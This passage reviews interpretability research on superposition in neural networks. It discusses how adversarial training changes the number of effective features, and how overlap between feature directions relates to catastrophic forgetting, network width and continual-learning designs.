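According to the paper, adversarial training adds features when the task is easy or the network is large (the abundance regime) and removes them when the task is hard or the network is small (the scarcity regime). The results shifted towards removal on Fashion-MNIST, which is harder than MNIST.

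Some results don't fit this pattern. With three classes, adversarial training often added features when it was weak and removed them when it was strong. Some fully connected networks had fewer effective features with two classes than with three. The evidence was also statistically weaker for fully connected networks than for convolutional ones.

The researchers varied both task difficulty and network width, and their results show that crowding helps predict whether adversarial training raises or lowers ψ, not how easy a network is to attack. But they ranked difficulty mainly by the number of classes and didn't calculate a ratio of features to width. The results rule out a simple rule that greater robustness always means a lower ψ, but they don't show that networks with a higher ψ are safer. The researchers leave the causal relationship open.

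An increase in ψ does not necessarily mean more overlap either. The paper reports changes relative to a normally trained network, so a doubling could be a rise from 0.2 to 0.4, which would still leave enough dimensions for each effective feature to have its own. This is most likely in wide networks with easy tasks, where ψ tended to rise.

### Can the results be reconciled?

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* offers an explanation for the cases where features disappear. It uses toy models with 100 features and 20 dimensions, as Gorton and Lewis did, and tests four levels of sparsity, with each feature active on 10% to 22% of inputs. Adversarial training made the networks drop more features at all four levels.

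To test which features the networks dropped, the paper uses a dataset with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones. An active strong feature was 30 times as large as an active weak one of the same original strength. After adversarial training, the networks dropped exactly the 70 weak features at every level of sparsity. With ordinary training, they dropped none at the two sparsest levels.

The paper calls the weak features "non-robust", a term from earlier work on image classifiers for patterns that help classification but are easy for an attacker to disturb. The design of this dataset makes the weak features vulnerable. At the sparsest level, an attack can change the input by a total of about 0.9, while a weak feature never exceeds 0.2, so the attack can erase any weak feature or make it appear several times stronger than it ever is. The range of sparsity was also chosen because the effect occurs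 there. Outside that range, ordinary and adversarial training gave similar results, with most features dropped at one end and all of them represented at the other.

The results are compatible if adversarial training removes easily disturbed features and, when the network has room, adds others that make its answers more robust. Toy models can show only the removal, because they are trained to copy a fixed set of features into a layer too narrow to hold them all. A classifier can also learn more features that indicate the same class. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* proposes that wide networks add such defensive features, but it did not match features before and after adversarial training, so it could not tell whether the new features were additions or replacements.

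This explanation could also account for the apparent conflict over ResNet-18. Robust versions seemed to have less superposition on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, but the deep layers gained effective features on CIFAR-10, which has ten. ImageNet, the harder task, would then fall in the scarcity regime. However, the two studies used different measures, which may instead be why their results differ.

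### How new learning disturbs old features

Overlap could cause forgetting because changing one feature's effect also changes the effects of features that overlap with it. Suppose a later layer has a weight vector u and responds to feature i, whose direction is wᵢ, with strength u · wᵢ. If a new task requires a stronger response to feature j, training might add ηwⱼ to u. If the directions have length one, the response to feature j increases by η and the response to feature i changes by η(wᵢ · wⱼ). When wᵢ · wⱼ is 0.3, the response to feature i changes by 30% as much as the response to feature j.

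Examples containing feature i correct such side effects when a network trains on both tasks together, but if it trains on one task after another, nothing corrects them unless the later training includes old examples.

*Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting* studied this process with known features. A fixed random network turned lists of features into input signals, and a fixed rule assigned the labels. The trained network compressed each signal into a few dimensions and predicted its label. Two versions of the experiment used 50 features and a compressed layer of nine or five dimensions. Each task had its own set of features, which outnumbered the layer's dimensions. Throughout training, the network also revisited a small store of old examples, a common defense against forgetting called replay.

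To measure a feature i, the researchers activated it alone and recorded its direction wᵢ in the compressed layer. They then calculated three quantities over the course of training:

- The strength R is the length of wᵢ.
- The overlap S is the sum of (wⱼ · wᵢ)²/R² over all other features j.
- The retention is the rate at which R changes, so a negative value means the feature is fading.

They fitted an equation that predicts retention from R, S and the time since the feature first appeared. Features faded fastest when they were both weak and overlapped heavily with others. For strong features, overlap mattered much less and was sometimes associated with slightly better retention. Sparser features overlapped more, but this did not always lead to more forgetting.

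The combination of R and S is closely related to feature capacity, the fraction of a dimension that a feature has to itself. Substituting these definitions into the formula for capacity gives

Cᵢ = R² / (R² + S).

A weak feature with a large S therefore has low capacity. For example, when S = 1, capacity is 0.2 at R = 0.5 and 0.8 at R = 2. The finding suggests that capacity could predict retention better than overlap alone, although the paper did not test capacity as a single predictor.

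The paper also measured the effective rank of each task's feature directions, which is roughly the number of dimensions they occupy. Effective rank was higher when features were sparser. At the start of a new task, it was about the same for tasks the network had already seen and tasks it had not. The paper did not use effective rank to predict retention, so it remains an open question whether tasks with higher effective rank are easier to remember.

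The researchers manipulated sparsity and observed the resulting overlap. They found the same main patterns at both widths, but did not compare forgetting across ratios of features to width. Retention describes the length of a direction, not accuracy on an old task. The terms in the fitted equation varied between runs, but the harmful effect of overlap on weak features was stable.

### Forgetting without more overlap

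Crowding features into a layer does not necessarily cause forgetting. In *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026) analyze a model in which each task has its own readout vectors and training can change each feature's direction separately. A feature that is inactive throughout the new task receives no update. If the tasks use entirely different features, the old task's directions and readouts therefore stay unchanged, however much the directions overlap. Weight decay removes this protection because it shrinks inactive features too.

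Forgetting is worse when tasks share active features but use them differently. In experiments, networks trained on five tasks in sequence forgot most when all features were active in every task but each task used only some of them. Features learned for earlier tasks kept receiving updates, but training on the new task did nothing to preserve them, so they weakened and overlapped more.

The model also suggests a different measure of available width. Updates move a feature along the new task's readout vectors, so a feature orthogonal to all of these vectors can avoid the updates. With m dimensions and p independent readout vectors, only m − p dimensions remain safe. When Masip and colleagues increased the number of readout vectors, the networks forgot more, with more overlap and more fading. This directly changed the space that the new task leaves for old features, which the number of features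 per dimension does not measure.

Adding more layers before the compressed one also made forgetting worse. These deeper networks forgot even when the tasks used different features, because training the shared earlier layers could change the old features indirectly.

Masip and colleagues looked for the same processes in a larger network by training a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 two classes at a time, with a separate output for each pair. They estimated the features with a crosscoder, a type of sparse autoencoder that learns one set of features for several versions of a network. The five most important features of each task weakened as training continued, but their overlap hardly changed.

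The researchers then built new outputs for the old tasks from the current feature directions. This should have restored accuracy if the features had only moved. It worked for the first task but helped only slightly with the others, which suggests that fading was the main cause of the lost accuracy. Overlap was higher in a version with one shared output for all the classes. The experiment was small, and its results depend on how well the crosscoder identified the features.

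### Width and forgetting

Widening a network while keeping its tasks the same should reduce crowding, and several studies have found that it also reduces forgetting. *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically* (2021) trained an image classifier on 20 tasks from CIFAR-100. Making the network eight times as wide reduced forgetting of the first task from 42% to 31%. *On the Diminishing Returns of Width for Continual Learning* (2024) found that the benefit shrinks as networks get wider.

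These results fit the crowding hypothesis, but there is another explanation. Under some conditions, the weights of a very wide network barely move from their starting values, so its features stay almost constant during training. Learning a new task then disturbs old tasks less, regardless of how many features share each dimension. *On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks* (2025) finds that width reduces forgetting under such conditions when training also stops early. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to measure both overlap and weight movement in the same networks.

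*Catastrophic Forgetting in Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) bounds forgetting using a different kind of overlap, in networks whose connections are learned curves instead of single weights. Each curve responds to limited ranges of its input, and two tasks interfere where they use the same ranges. The paper argues that tasks with more intrinsic dimensions overlap more and are therefore harder to retain. However, its bound includes the radius of these ranges raised to the power of the sum of the tasks' intrinsic dimensions, and this term grows with dimension only if the radius is greater than 1.

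Capacity may also matter less than whether a network can keep tasks apart. *Context Channel Capacity* (2026) compares several designs, including a hypernetwork, which generates the weights of another network from a signal that identifies the task. The hypernetwork had fewer than 100,000 parameters but could avoid forgetting entirely, while a system with 2.7 million parameters forgot a great deal. The paper proposes predicting forgetting from how much information about the current task can reach the parameters used for prediction. Every method in which no such information could reach them forgot substantially. This is evidence that total size does not explain forgetting, but the paper compares very different designs and measures their size in parameters, so it does not test whether more features per dimension cause more forgetting within a given design.
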